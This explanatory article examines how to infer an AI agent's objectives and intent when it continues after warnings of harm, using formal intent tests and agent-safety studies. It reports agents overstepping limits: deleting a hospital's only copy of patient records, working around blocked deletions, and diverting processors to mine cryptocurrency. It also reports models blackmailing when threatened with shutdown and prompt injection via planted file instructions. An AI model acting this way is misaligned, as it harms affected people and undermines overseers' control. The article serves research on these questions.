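# Inferring Objectives and Intent When AI Agents Continue After Warnings of Harm

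## What it means for an AI agent to continue after a warning

An AI agent is software in which a language model, a program that has learned to produce text, operates other programs on someone's behalf. Agents read mail, write code, fill in forms and delete files. Sometimes an agent receives information that its next step will hurt someone, or that someone has forbidden it, and takes the step anyway. People who read the record afterwards tend to say that the agent "meant to" do it or "didn't care". It is disputed whether these words fit, partly because nobody has settled whether language models have mental states.

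### How an agent works

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the machine and the user's request. The model then generates text that either answers the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists a folder's contents. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

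The model's memory of the task is, in effect, whatever the harness sends back to it. Because prompt length is limited, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version when a session passes a set length, a step called compaction. The shorter version may leave out a warning from early in the session. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer, and harnesses differ in how they handle this text. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, sent each agent its earlier replies and actions but not its earlier reasoning. An agent set up this way can note a danger in its reasoning at one step and no longer have that text at the next.

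The transcript is the record that remains after an agent's run. It contains the agent's inputs, its actions and their results, and its chain of thought if the harness kept it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. Automatic summaries of transcripts can also be wrong, so in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), human checkers first establish whether the reported action took place, ignoring words such as "malicious" as they do.

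### The hospital server and four kinds of warning

In a hypothetical case, a hospital administrator asks an agent to free 200 gigabytes on the records server before the nightly backup. The agent lists the largest folders. One of them, at 240 gigabytes, contains a short text file in which the records department states that the folder holds the only copy of several thousand patients' records. The agent opens the text file, deletes the folder, checks the free space and reports that the job is done.

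An agent receives a warning when information reaches it during a task that its action is harmful or forbidden. The text file states a fact about harm but forbids nothing, and it leaves the conclusion to the reader. The administrator could instead have put a prior prohibition in the instructions ("never delete anything from the patient archive"). An agent can break such a rule without foreseeing any harm, since the rule gives no reason. The server's software might have produced an automatic notice that no backup of the folder exists. Such notices also appear when nothing is at stake, so overriding one is weaker evidence of the agent's objectives or intent. Or a nurse, seeing the deletion begin, might have written to the agent that her ward needs those records tomorrow. This would be an objection from a person affected, who knows the harm at first hand but may have no authority over the agent.

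Whether an agent heeds a warning can depend heavily on how the warning reaches it. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, an email asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. The session page lists the tub's temperature as 40 °C, and the client's record says she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The researchers then added one sentence stating the conflict, either in the requester's email or in the user's own instruction. Across four configurations of DeepSeek models, agents carried out the harmful step in 7.4 to 58.3% of runs when the sentence was in the email, and in 0.9 to 17.0% when it was in the instruction. The lower rates changed little when the user quoted the requester word for word, so most of the gap came from the channel rather than the speaker. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the harmful step in at most 0.2% of runs in either condition, though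 three of their five configurations also failed to make many harmless bookings.

An agent registers a warning when the warning's content affects its later reasoning or action. In the same experiments, a warning could appear in the agent's input without being registered. In the version where no sentence stated the conflict and the agent had to connect the two facts itself, server logs show that the decisive page was on screen in at least 99.3% of the runs that passed through it. With reasoning switched off, one DeepSeek model did not mention the decisive fact in 98.8% of its harmful runs, at least in the 400-character previews that the judges read. With reasoning on, a later build registered the danger in 81 to 87% of its harmful runs, writing the conflict down before confirming the booking. This does not establish why it continued, and Zhou and colleagues caution that written reasoning need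 not reflect what drives the action.

### Objective, intent and policy

The agent's task is what the administrator told it to do. Its objective is the outcome its actions are organised to bring about, whether or not anyone gave it that outcome, so its objective can differ from its task. An agent intends an outcome if it chose its action in order to bring that outcome about. Used this way, neither "objective" nor "intent" implies a conscious state.

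*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for intent. An agent intends to cause an outcome *o* by an action *a* if another action *a′* would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to cause *o*. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that this will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money had been certain to arrive anyway. But he would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway, so its destruction is a side effect, an outcome that his action caused but that played no part in why he chose it.

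Bob has direct intent towards the money, because he sought it. Direct intent covers means as well as ends. Towards the car he has at most oblique intent, which applies to an outcome that an agent did not seek but foresaw as virtually certain. On the hospital server the two kinds of intent are easy to confuse, because deleting the folder and losing the records look like a single event. The test distinguishes them. Suppose a technician is about to install a new disk, which will provide the space even if the agent leaves the folder alone. If the agent would now leave it alone, it sought the space. Suppose instead that a fault is about to corrupt the records permanently, so they will be lost either way, but the files will keep filling the disk. If the agent would still prefer to delete the folder, it did not seek the loss.

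Both suppositions are interventions, meaning deliberate changes to one feature of the situation to see whether behaviour changes. They test the agent's policy, the rule by which it maps what it observes to what it does. Behaviour is goal-directed if it changes when either the outcome's value or the link between action and outcome changes. Psychologists use the same idea for animals and people, and *Hierarchical Action Control* sets the stricter standard that an action must respond to both changes. Reactive behaviour follows from present input or past training and does not change when its outcome does. Human habits are a familiar example. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes how repetition in a stable setting produces habits and how inflexible they become.

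### Five explanations of one deletion

The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* uses "unsanctioned behaviour" to mean action that violates norms or human intentions in the situation. The term covers the deletion without specifying its cause, and at least five explanations fit the transcript.

The agent may have sought the loss, though not necessarily out of malice. An attacker could have planted an instruction to destroy the archive in a file the agent read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists such planted instructions among the causes of 21 of 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Or the folder might also have held material that could lead the hospital to restrict the agent, which would give the agent a reason to delete it. UK AISI notes that adversarial tests have produced such deletions.

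An agent that continues after a warning may want what the action achieves and accept the harm it causes. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave a model a series of choices between doing harm to preserve its goal and refusing at the goal's expense. The importance of the goal and the severity of the harm, added together, explained over half of the variation in held-out choices. The results show how an agent can take a warning into account and still continue because its goal outweighs the harm, though they cover only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

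The agent may have lost or overlooked the warning. If it read the text file at step 12 and deleted the folder at step 90, compaction may have removed the warning from its context in between. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which instructions had dropped out of the agent's context and 38 in which the agent ignored them. An agent can also overlook information simply because it read it much earlier. Zhou and colleagues paused one model just before the final click and asked whether to go ahead. It answered "stop" in 29 to 45% of harmful tasks when the decisive fact was on the site's own record in front of it, but in only 2 to 14% when it had read the fact several screens earlier in an email.

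The agent may also have judged the warning false or inapplicable. The text file might be four years old, the server might look like a test machine, or the administrator's request might seem to outrank a note from another department. An agent that thinks the note is out of date does not foresee the loss, but one that believes the note and still puts the request first does, which comes close to accepting the loss. A similar judgment may explain a side result from Zhou and colleagues. When they replaced safety limits with spending limits, one model broke the user's stated limit in 38.5 to 61.0% of runs. They suggest that the agents often treated a budget as negotiable.

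Last, the agent may have been repeating a routine. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes how one can start. A user asks an agent to delete a trivial file, the agent asks for confirmation, and the user tells it to just do it. The agent saves a note that this user prefers action over confirmation, even for irreversible steps. The paper then tests the agent with a riskier request, to remove the step that reapplies an access policy to stored data. Agents without the note acted unsafely in 0 of 10 runs. The paper concludes that agents overgeneralise from harmless exchanges like the first one.

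| Explanation | Intent towards the loss | If disposable files offered the same space | Repair that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought the loss | Direct | Deletes the records anyway | Remove the objective, or the access |
| Sought the space, accepted the loss | Oblique, if the loss was virtually certain | Deletes the disposable files | Offer alternatives; make the harm weigh more |
| Warning never registered | None | Picks either | Put the warning in the instruction and keep it there |
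| Judged the warning false or inapplicable | None if it disbelieved the warning; otherwise oblique | Picks either, if it disbelieved the warning | Make warnings checkable; state which instruction prevails |
| Repeated a routine | None | Picks whatever the routine picks | Clear the stored habit; require confirmation |

### Why the difference matters

The number of deletions alone doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do next. Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate of harmful action into two factors, the share of runs that reach a decision and the share of those decisions that are harmful. Suppose that in 100 runs on the hospital server, the agent deletes the folder 10 times, refuses 10 times and runs out of steps in the other 80. Only 10% of all runs end in deletion, but half of the runs that reach a decision do, so a more capable agent that finishes its work could do far more damage.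 In their simulated agent settings, low rates of harmful action came mostly from runs that never reached a decision. The cause of each decision also matters. UK AISI reasons that if clarifying the instructions stops a deletion, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation for it. It treats deletions that become more frequent when the agent's goals conflict with its operators' as a sign of a broader problem, which is more likely to appear in untested situations.

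Intent may not matter for repair when a safeguard can hold back an agent's actions, whatever explains them. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user approves them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject it in the other 3. This filesystem would probably have saved the records on the hospital server. But it protects only what a machine can hold back, which excludes a password the agent has already sent to a stranger. In such cases, the hospital has to rely on what the agent tends to do.

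Who is responsible also depends on why the agent continued. If compaction dropped the warning, responsibility may lie with whoever built the harness. If the agent followed a careless request that seemed to override the note, it may lie with the hospital, and if training produced an agent that seeks such losses, it may lie with the developer. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that measures how closely an agent's policy matches one that would bring about a given outcome, treats evidence of intentional behaviour as a necessary step towards accountability, but leaves open who should be liable. The law also recognises some degrees of fault that don't require intent.

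There are five competing views on how to tell which explanation is true. The first is that goals are patterns in behaviour, so an agent has whatever objective best explains and predicts what it does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts from this use of goal attribution. The second is that intent shows only when someone changes the situation. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) take a similar approach in *Discovering Agents*, defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. The third view is more sceptical and holds that continued action is often reactive or confused, and better explained by a lost note or a misread request than by any objective. Fourth, some researchers look for motives inside the system. They assume, as *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the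 Beholder* (2025) describes it, that goals correspond to distinct states of the model that probes can measure. The fifth is the legal view that people assign intent by rule, based on what the agent did and the information the warning had given it.

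## The view that goals are patterns in behaviour

On the first view, a system has a goal, or objective, if treating it as having one lets an observer predict its behaviour well. The observer doesn't need to look inside the system or decide whether it has experiences. People already judge one another this way. If a neighbour sees a man try his front door, feel under the mat and then walk round to the back window, the neighbour concludes that he wants to get in.

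### Persistence and plasticity

An early statement of the view came out of wartime engineering. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). They then wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event.

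Rosenblueth and colleagues' example of a purposeful machine is a torpedo that seeks its target. A clock doesn't qualify, even though its maker had a purpose, because its hands don't move towards a particular final condition. The torpedo uses negative feedback, in which signals from the target correct its course whenever it strays. The researchers admitted that the words "may be interpreted" in their definition are vague, but kept the concept of purpose because they found it useful.

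Philosophers later looked for more precise marks of purpose. Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), emphasised plasticity, the capacity to reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. Ernest Nagel added persistence, the tendency of a system to keep heading for the end when something disturbs it. The psychologist Fritz Heider thought that people infer each other's aims in a similar way, by noticing that someone reaches the same end by varied means.

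The two marks are stronger evidence of a goal together than apart. Suppose the hospital server blocks the agent's first attempt to delete the folder. An agent that sends the same failing command twenty times is persistent, but so is a program stuck in a loop. If the agent instead changes the folder's permissions and, when that fails, moves the files to a temporary directory that empties itself overnight, its attempts have little in common except the result they would produce. Attributing a goal to the agent explains all of these attempts together, when each would otherwise need its own explanation.

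### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this idea into a general account of belief and desire. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system works as its maker planned. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it would believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. Someone playing chess against a computer has little choice but to take the intentional stance, because they cannot trace the machine's calculations during a game. They can still expect it to protect its queen.

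Dennett thought that such predictions succeed because they pick up real patterns in behaviour. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that data contain a pattern if they can be described more compactly than by listing every item. "It is trying to win" compactly describes a long series of chess moves, even if it gets some of them wrong. An observer who refused to use that description would miss something true about the moves.

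Infants seem to reason in a similar way before they can say much. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues (1995) showed twelve-month-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle, and then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it took the new, straight path, even though they had already seen the jump. Longer looking usually indicates surprise, so they had apparently expected the circle to reach its goal efficiently. Csibra and Gergely argue that this reasoning needs only an action, a goal and the constraints of the situation, and that the infant doesn't have to attribute any mental state to the circle.

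### Agents and devices

Dennett gave no number for how well the intentional stance has to predict behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) supplied one by comparing two families of descriptions. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, for example "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent description names a goal and predicts the actions that would best achieve it, allowing for some mistakes. Both families predict the system's trajectory, which is the sequence of its observations and actions.

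Each family has many members, so Orseau and colleagues average the probabilities that the members give to the trajectory, weighting each member by its plausibility beforehand. Let *A* be this average for agents and *D* the average for devices. If the observer starts out thinking the two families equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | trajectory) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

They applied the formula to a small grid world in which a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. The devices react to the cell in front of them and to their own last move, while each agent heads for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the negative logarithm of the path's probability was 18.16 for devices and 11.31 for agents. The difference of 6.85 means the path was about 940 times (e^6.85) as probable under the agent family as under the device family, so the probability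 that the triangle is an agent is about 0.999.

The table gives the results for this path and four others. A lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device (−ln *D*) | Agent (−ln *A*) | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, if goals may change |
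| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

A system doesn't have to be competent to count as an agent. The 66-step path was clumsy, but the balloon was hard to reach, so a system without a goal would probably never have got there. The classification also depends heavily on the observer's assumptions. When Orseau and colleagues allowed only one goal per path, the agent figure for the path that changed direction rose from 30.30 to 92.14, and the device description fit better.

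### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how strongly a system pursues a particular goal, and compare the goal's predictions with chance rather than with devices. They start with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it satisfies the goal. They then work out how an agent with that goal would behave at every level of skill, assuming as little else about it as possible. For a single decision, such an agent chooses option *d* with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility of *d*). When *β* is zero the agent chooses at random, and as *β* rises it settles on the best option. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever *β* best predicts the system's real choices among *n* options:

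MEG = max over *β* of E[ln *p*<sub>β</sub>(*d*) − ln(1/*n*)]

Here *p*<sub>β</sub>(*d*) is the probability the model assigns to the option the system chose, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. If there are several decisions, their contributions are added together.

For example, a mouse stands between two squares, sees which one contains cheese, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and one that moved at random would score zero. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results were an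 accident, and always avoiding the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always reaching it.

Achieving a goal is better evidence that an agent was aiming for it when the goal is hard to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid world with a cliff by gradually enlarging the target and scoring how goal-directed the optimal policies for each version were towards it. The scores fell as the target grew, because more policies would have done well without aiming for it. This also explains why persistence and plasticity count as marks of purpose. If a server is full of junk, an agent may have freed space by accident, since deleting almost anything would do it. If the agent frees the space despite a refused command and a locked folder, it is much less likely to have done so by accident.

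Researchers can't compute MEG from a transcript alone, because they need to run other policies in the same environment to learn what those would have achieved. The score also depends on which outcomes they choose to consider. Any system whose choices involve no randomness gets the highest possible score when those outcomes are its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal very little.

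### Language models as interpretable systems

Philosophers call this view interpretationism when they apply it to beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), whom Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, summarise it as the view that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Beliefs and desires have to be inferred together, because what the hospital agent's deletion shows about its desires depends on whether it believed the text file.

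Smolin and Wilder tested the half of this view that concerns belief. They asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two experimental conditions produced the higher result. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group. For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Attributing beliefs to highly capable models therefore helps predict their answers, at least when they are uncertain about a yes-or-no question. The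 study provides less evidence about desire, because the researchers set the payoffs for many of the decisions.

The evidence about goals is less systematic. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models' outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them. They find the models' behaviour in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence of goals.

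In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) tries to avoid the dispute about minds by proposing generalised propositional attitudes, which are broader counterparts of belief and desire that a system can have without a mind. He explains that the type of attitude matters because a system that represents a dangerous outcome may believe it has occurred or may have it as a goal. If the hospital agent's reasoning contains the words "patient records permanently removed", the agent may be noting a consequence or stating an aim. Chalmers doesn't restrict the evidence to behaviour, however, and much of his proposal concerns inferring these attitudes from a system's internal mechanisms.

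In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a May 2026 lecture, Chalmers describes language models as at least "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that desire, whether or not the desire is real. Chalmers attributes these states to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the underlying model. If he is right, a goal that explains the run on the hospital server may not carry over to another run of the same model.

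On this view, a system can have a goal that nobody gave it. A clock, by contrast, serves its maker's purpose without having a goal of its own. *Goals Without Authors*, from the research organisation LawZero, uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that a system's designers never specified. LawZero traces such behaviour to training. A model first learns to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing aims. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, then pushes it to act as a coherent agent. As a real example, LawZero cites a report by Alibaba researchers that one of their agents had connected to an outside address and diverted company processors to mine cryptocurrency.

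The Alibaba agent may well have had a goal that nobody gave it, but the case is weak evidence for LawZero's account of where such goals come from, because it doesn't show what in the agent's training produced the behaviour. LawZero also has an interest in the conclusion, since it is developing an alternative design that it says has no reason to seek goals. It concedes that the laboratory studies it cites contained contrived elements. In one, several models used blackmail when threatened with shutdown, but Claude stopped after researchers told it to put ethical principles first. If one instruction can remove the behaviour, an observer who expects the model to protect itself in every situation will often be wrong.

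### Thermostats and ELIZA

If predicting a system's behaviour by assigning it a goal is enough for it to have that goal, a thermostat seems to want the room at 20 °C. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, raises a similar difficulty with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions. On this view, ELIZA would have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, but Congdon feels that it differs from a modern language model in more than degree.

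One reply is to accept that simple things have goals. Chalmers thinks it plausible that a thermostat has one in his generalised sense, which implies little as long as "goal" doesn't imply a mind. Dennett's reply is stricter. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains it, a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. The thermostat is a borderline case. Orseau and colleagues point out that "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting", so attributing a goal adds almost nothing to the explanation. ELIZA fails the test more clearly, because a short list of rules for rearranging sentences predicts its replies better than attributing curiosity to it does.

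AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, is at the other extreme. Its policy network can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is four words. A language model agent making hundreds of tool calls is more like AlphaGo than a thermostat, since no short rule is likely to cover everything it does.

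A more technical version of the objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function is contrived enough, for example one that rewards exactly the commands the agent typed. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting researchers exclude the system's own actions from the outcomes they consider. They also mention penalising complicated goals. Both remedies rule out goals that merely repeat what the system did.

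### An observer's convenience

Attributing a goal to a system might predict its behaviour well and still reflect the observer's way of describing it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and several interpretations may be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. The paper illustrates the problem with MacDermott and colleagues' mouse, which may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns, an observer can't distinguish pursuit from random wandering.

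Orseau and colleagues accept part of this. They describe their probability as subjective, and it depends on the observer's background knowledge and on what counts as a device. If any computer program counts as a device, then so does a planner with the goal written into it. An observer can then redescribe every agent as a device with limited added complexity, however long the trajectory. But the program still has to contain the goal, so calling the system a device doesn't remove the goal.

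The observer's choices also don't guarantee a successful prediction. One person may suspect that the hospital agent seeks free space, and another that it seeks the administrator's approval. Each suspicion implies a prediction about what the agent will do next, and either can turn out to be false. Sometimes two goals fit the available transcripts equally well because the transcripts are too few or too similar, and more evidence may show which goal fits better. Dennett went further and allowed that two interpretations might both succeed with no deeper fact to decide between them. Someone who holds that goals are patterns could also accept the recommendation in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* to place agents in realistic simulations and examine features such as their persistence and their sensitivity to norms, without assuming any mental states.

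### What varied attempts show on the hospital server

On this view, the single deletion in the hospital transcript is weak evidence of any goal. The most informative step may be the last one, in which the agent checked the free space, because this resembles the feedback that guides a torpedo. The agent did not check whether anyone could recover the records. That fits the goal of freeing space somewhat better than the goal of destroying records, although an agent that had learned to finish every job with a check would have done the same.

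The evidence that the agent is pursuing the folder's removal would be stronger if the server blocked the deletion and the agent kept trying. Suppose that after the agent has read the text file, the server blocks the deletion three times. Each time the agent can stop, ask the administrator, do something unrelated, or find another way to remove the folder, and each time it finds another way. An agent choosing at random among these four options would do this in one run out of 64. If the agent is pursuing the folder's removal and picks the effective option nine times out of ten, the probability is 0.73, about 47 times as high. A stronger alternative explanation than chance is that the agent may have learned in training to answer any refusal with a more forceful command. A device description with that rule could predict the three steps just as well as the goal does. The goal becomes the better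 explanation when the workarounds are new and each suits its particular obstacle.

If the agent registered the warning, its further attempts are evidence that it did not give great weight to the patients' records, since an agent that did would stop or ask. Before inferring what the agent wanted, an observer therefore needs evidence of what it believed, perhaps from separate questions like Smolin and Wilder's.

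Even then, we can't tell from the attempts which goal the agent has. It would keep trying whether it wanted to free space, finish the task, please the administrator or destroy the records. If every available option either frees the space and loses the records or does neither, the two outcomes get the same MEG score. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that when an agent's choices affect an outcome only through some intermediate condition, the agent scores at least as high for the condition as for the outcome. This makes means hard to distinguish from ends. For example, an agent that removes folders only to gain space will score at least as high for which folders are gone as for the space itself.

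To separate these goals, an observer needs a situation in which they would lead to different actions, and causal definitions of intent such as Ward and colleagues' include this requirement. The agent's own workarounds sometimes create such a situation. If it can't delete the folder, it may clear 200 gigabytes of old log files instead, which suggests that its goal is to free space. If it then returns and deletes the folder, the need for space no longer explains that deletion.

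## Testing intent by changing the situation

If an agent's workaround frees the space and loses the records, an observer can't tell which of the two the agent wanted, however often the agent repeats it. On the second view, intent depends on what an agent would do if some outcome were certain to happen anyway, so the observer has to change the situation to test it. A man who plans to drive to the station only to collect his sister will stay at home if he hears that she has already taken a taxi. If he still goes, he had another reason.

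### Systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues use the same idea to decide what counts as an agent. They contrast a firm with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Because the rock stops the water so well, an observer who looks only at what it does, as Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices requires, could mistake it for an agent. But the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

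In another example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips into the opposite one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse's best choice is right, which gets it the cheese 70% of the time. The mouse should switch to left if someone moves the cheese there, or if the cheese stays on the right but the ice now usually sends the mouse to the square it didn't choose. A mouse that adjusts to both changes is going for the cheese, while one that has only learned to turn right would keep choosing right.

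The mouse can adjust only to changes it knows about. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that an agent can take into account when it chooses a policy from changes made afterwards without its knowledge. If the hospital's technicians have secretly copied the patients' folder and the agent deletes the original, the copy's existence is not evidence of what the agent wanted. To test the agent's intent, someone would have to tell it about the copy before it decides whether to delete the folder.

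Under this requirement, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a heater that cools. Kenton and colleagues similarly treat the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer changes once training ends. A language model's parameters are also fixed by the time it works on a hospital server. Ward and colleagues reply that language models still adapt to new information in their prompts, which may be enough for the test to apply.

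MacDermott and colleagues object that the result of Kenton and colleagues' method depends on how the researcher draws the model. The mouse counts as an agent only if the model includes extra variables for the ice, the cheese and the mouse's decision rule, although the models with and without them describe essentially the same situation. MacDermott and colleagues also prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer, since systems can be goal-directed to different degrees.

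### Structural causal influence models

Ward and colleagues state their test of intent exactly by using a structural causal influence model, or SCIM. A SCIM contains variables, arrows showing which variables affect which, and rules for how they do so. The agent chooses the value of a decision variable. A utility variable measures how well things turn out for the agent, and the other variables are chance variables. In the case of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, the decision is whether to start the fire. It affects two chance variables, whether the insurer pays and whether Alice's car survives. The payment affects Bob's utility.

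Every variable except the decision has a rule that gives its value, for example "the insurer pays if the garage burns". Rules can also depend on background conditions whose causes are outside the model, such as the weather that night. The model includes probabilities for these conditions, and a setting is one complete way they could turn out. The agent's policy is the rule for the decision. An observer who knows the policy and the setting can calculate every other variable. The policy's expected utility is the average of the agent's utility over all settings, weighted by their probabilities.

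An intervention replaces one rule and leaves the others unchanged. If "the insurer pays" replaces "the insurer pays if the garage burns", Bob gets the money whatever he does. Making this change differs from learning that the insurer has paid. Under the original rule, a neighbour who hears about the payment has evidence of a fire, but a guaranteed payment is no evidence of one.

A SCIM can represent the world or an agent's beliefs about it, and intent depends on the agent's beliefs. In a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to kill his uncle and is so agitated that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he believed they were different people. A hospital agent that thinks the text file is out of date is in a similar position.

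### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Ward and colleagues built on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which defines intent in two steps. The first step is to determine which variables an agent intends to affect. Suppose a variable already had the value that the agent's action would give it. If some other action would then be at least as good for the agent, the agent acted in order to affect that variable.

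This test can miss an agent's intentions if it is applied to one variable at a time and the agent has several motives, each of which would be enough for them to act. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man plants a bomb where two people will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 units of utility to him. If the first person were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the second, and vice versa, so the test would imply that he intended neither death. They therefore let the observer fix several variables together and look for the smallest set that would leave the man with no reason to plant the bomb. This set contains both deaths, so he intended both.

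The result also depends on the reference set, which is the set of other actions the observer considers. Suppose someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. Likewise, the hospital agent may delete the patients' folder rather than do nothing because it wants to gain space, but that doesn't explain why it chose the folder over 200 gigabytes of old logs. It needs another reason for that choice, which may only be that running one command is quicker than running fifty.

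The second step identifies which outcome the agent intends. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient to die, even if the operation kills him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose that the agent intends the best outcome it considers possible.

Ward and colleagues find that this step can lead the definition to attribute intent towards an outcome the agent can't influence, and to miss the outcome that explains the agent's choice. They illustrate both faults with an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility when the user watches. It can show something that suits the user's tastes or something addictive. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its highest possible reward, but the algorithm can't affect whether this happens. Because sleep produces the best outcome,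 Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep. It also implies that the algorithm does not intend ordinary watching, even though that is the reason it chose the video.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward and colleagues start from the test that the garage case illustrated earlier: an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good were that action also guaranteed to cause it. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative from the reference set, and *Y* a set of variables. The observer holds *Y* at the values that π would have given it and asks whether the agent would do at least as well with π′:

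E<sub>π</sub>[*U*] ≤ E<sub>π′</sub>[*U*<sub>*Y*←π</sub>]

The left side is the agent's expected utility from what it actually does. The right side is its expected utility from the alternative when the outcomes in *Y* happen anyway. If the inequality holds, those outcomes are enough to explain why the agent preferred π to π′.

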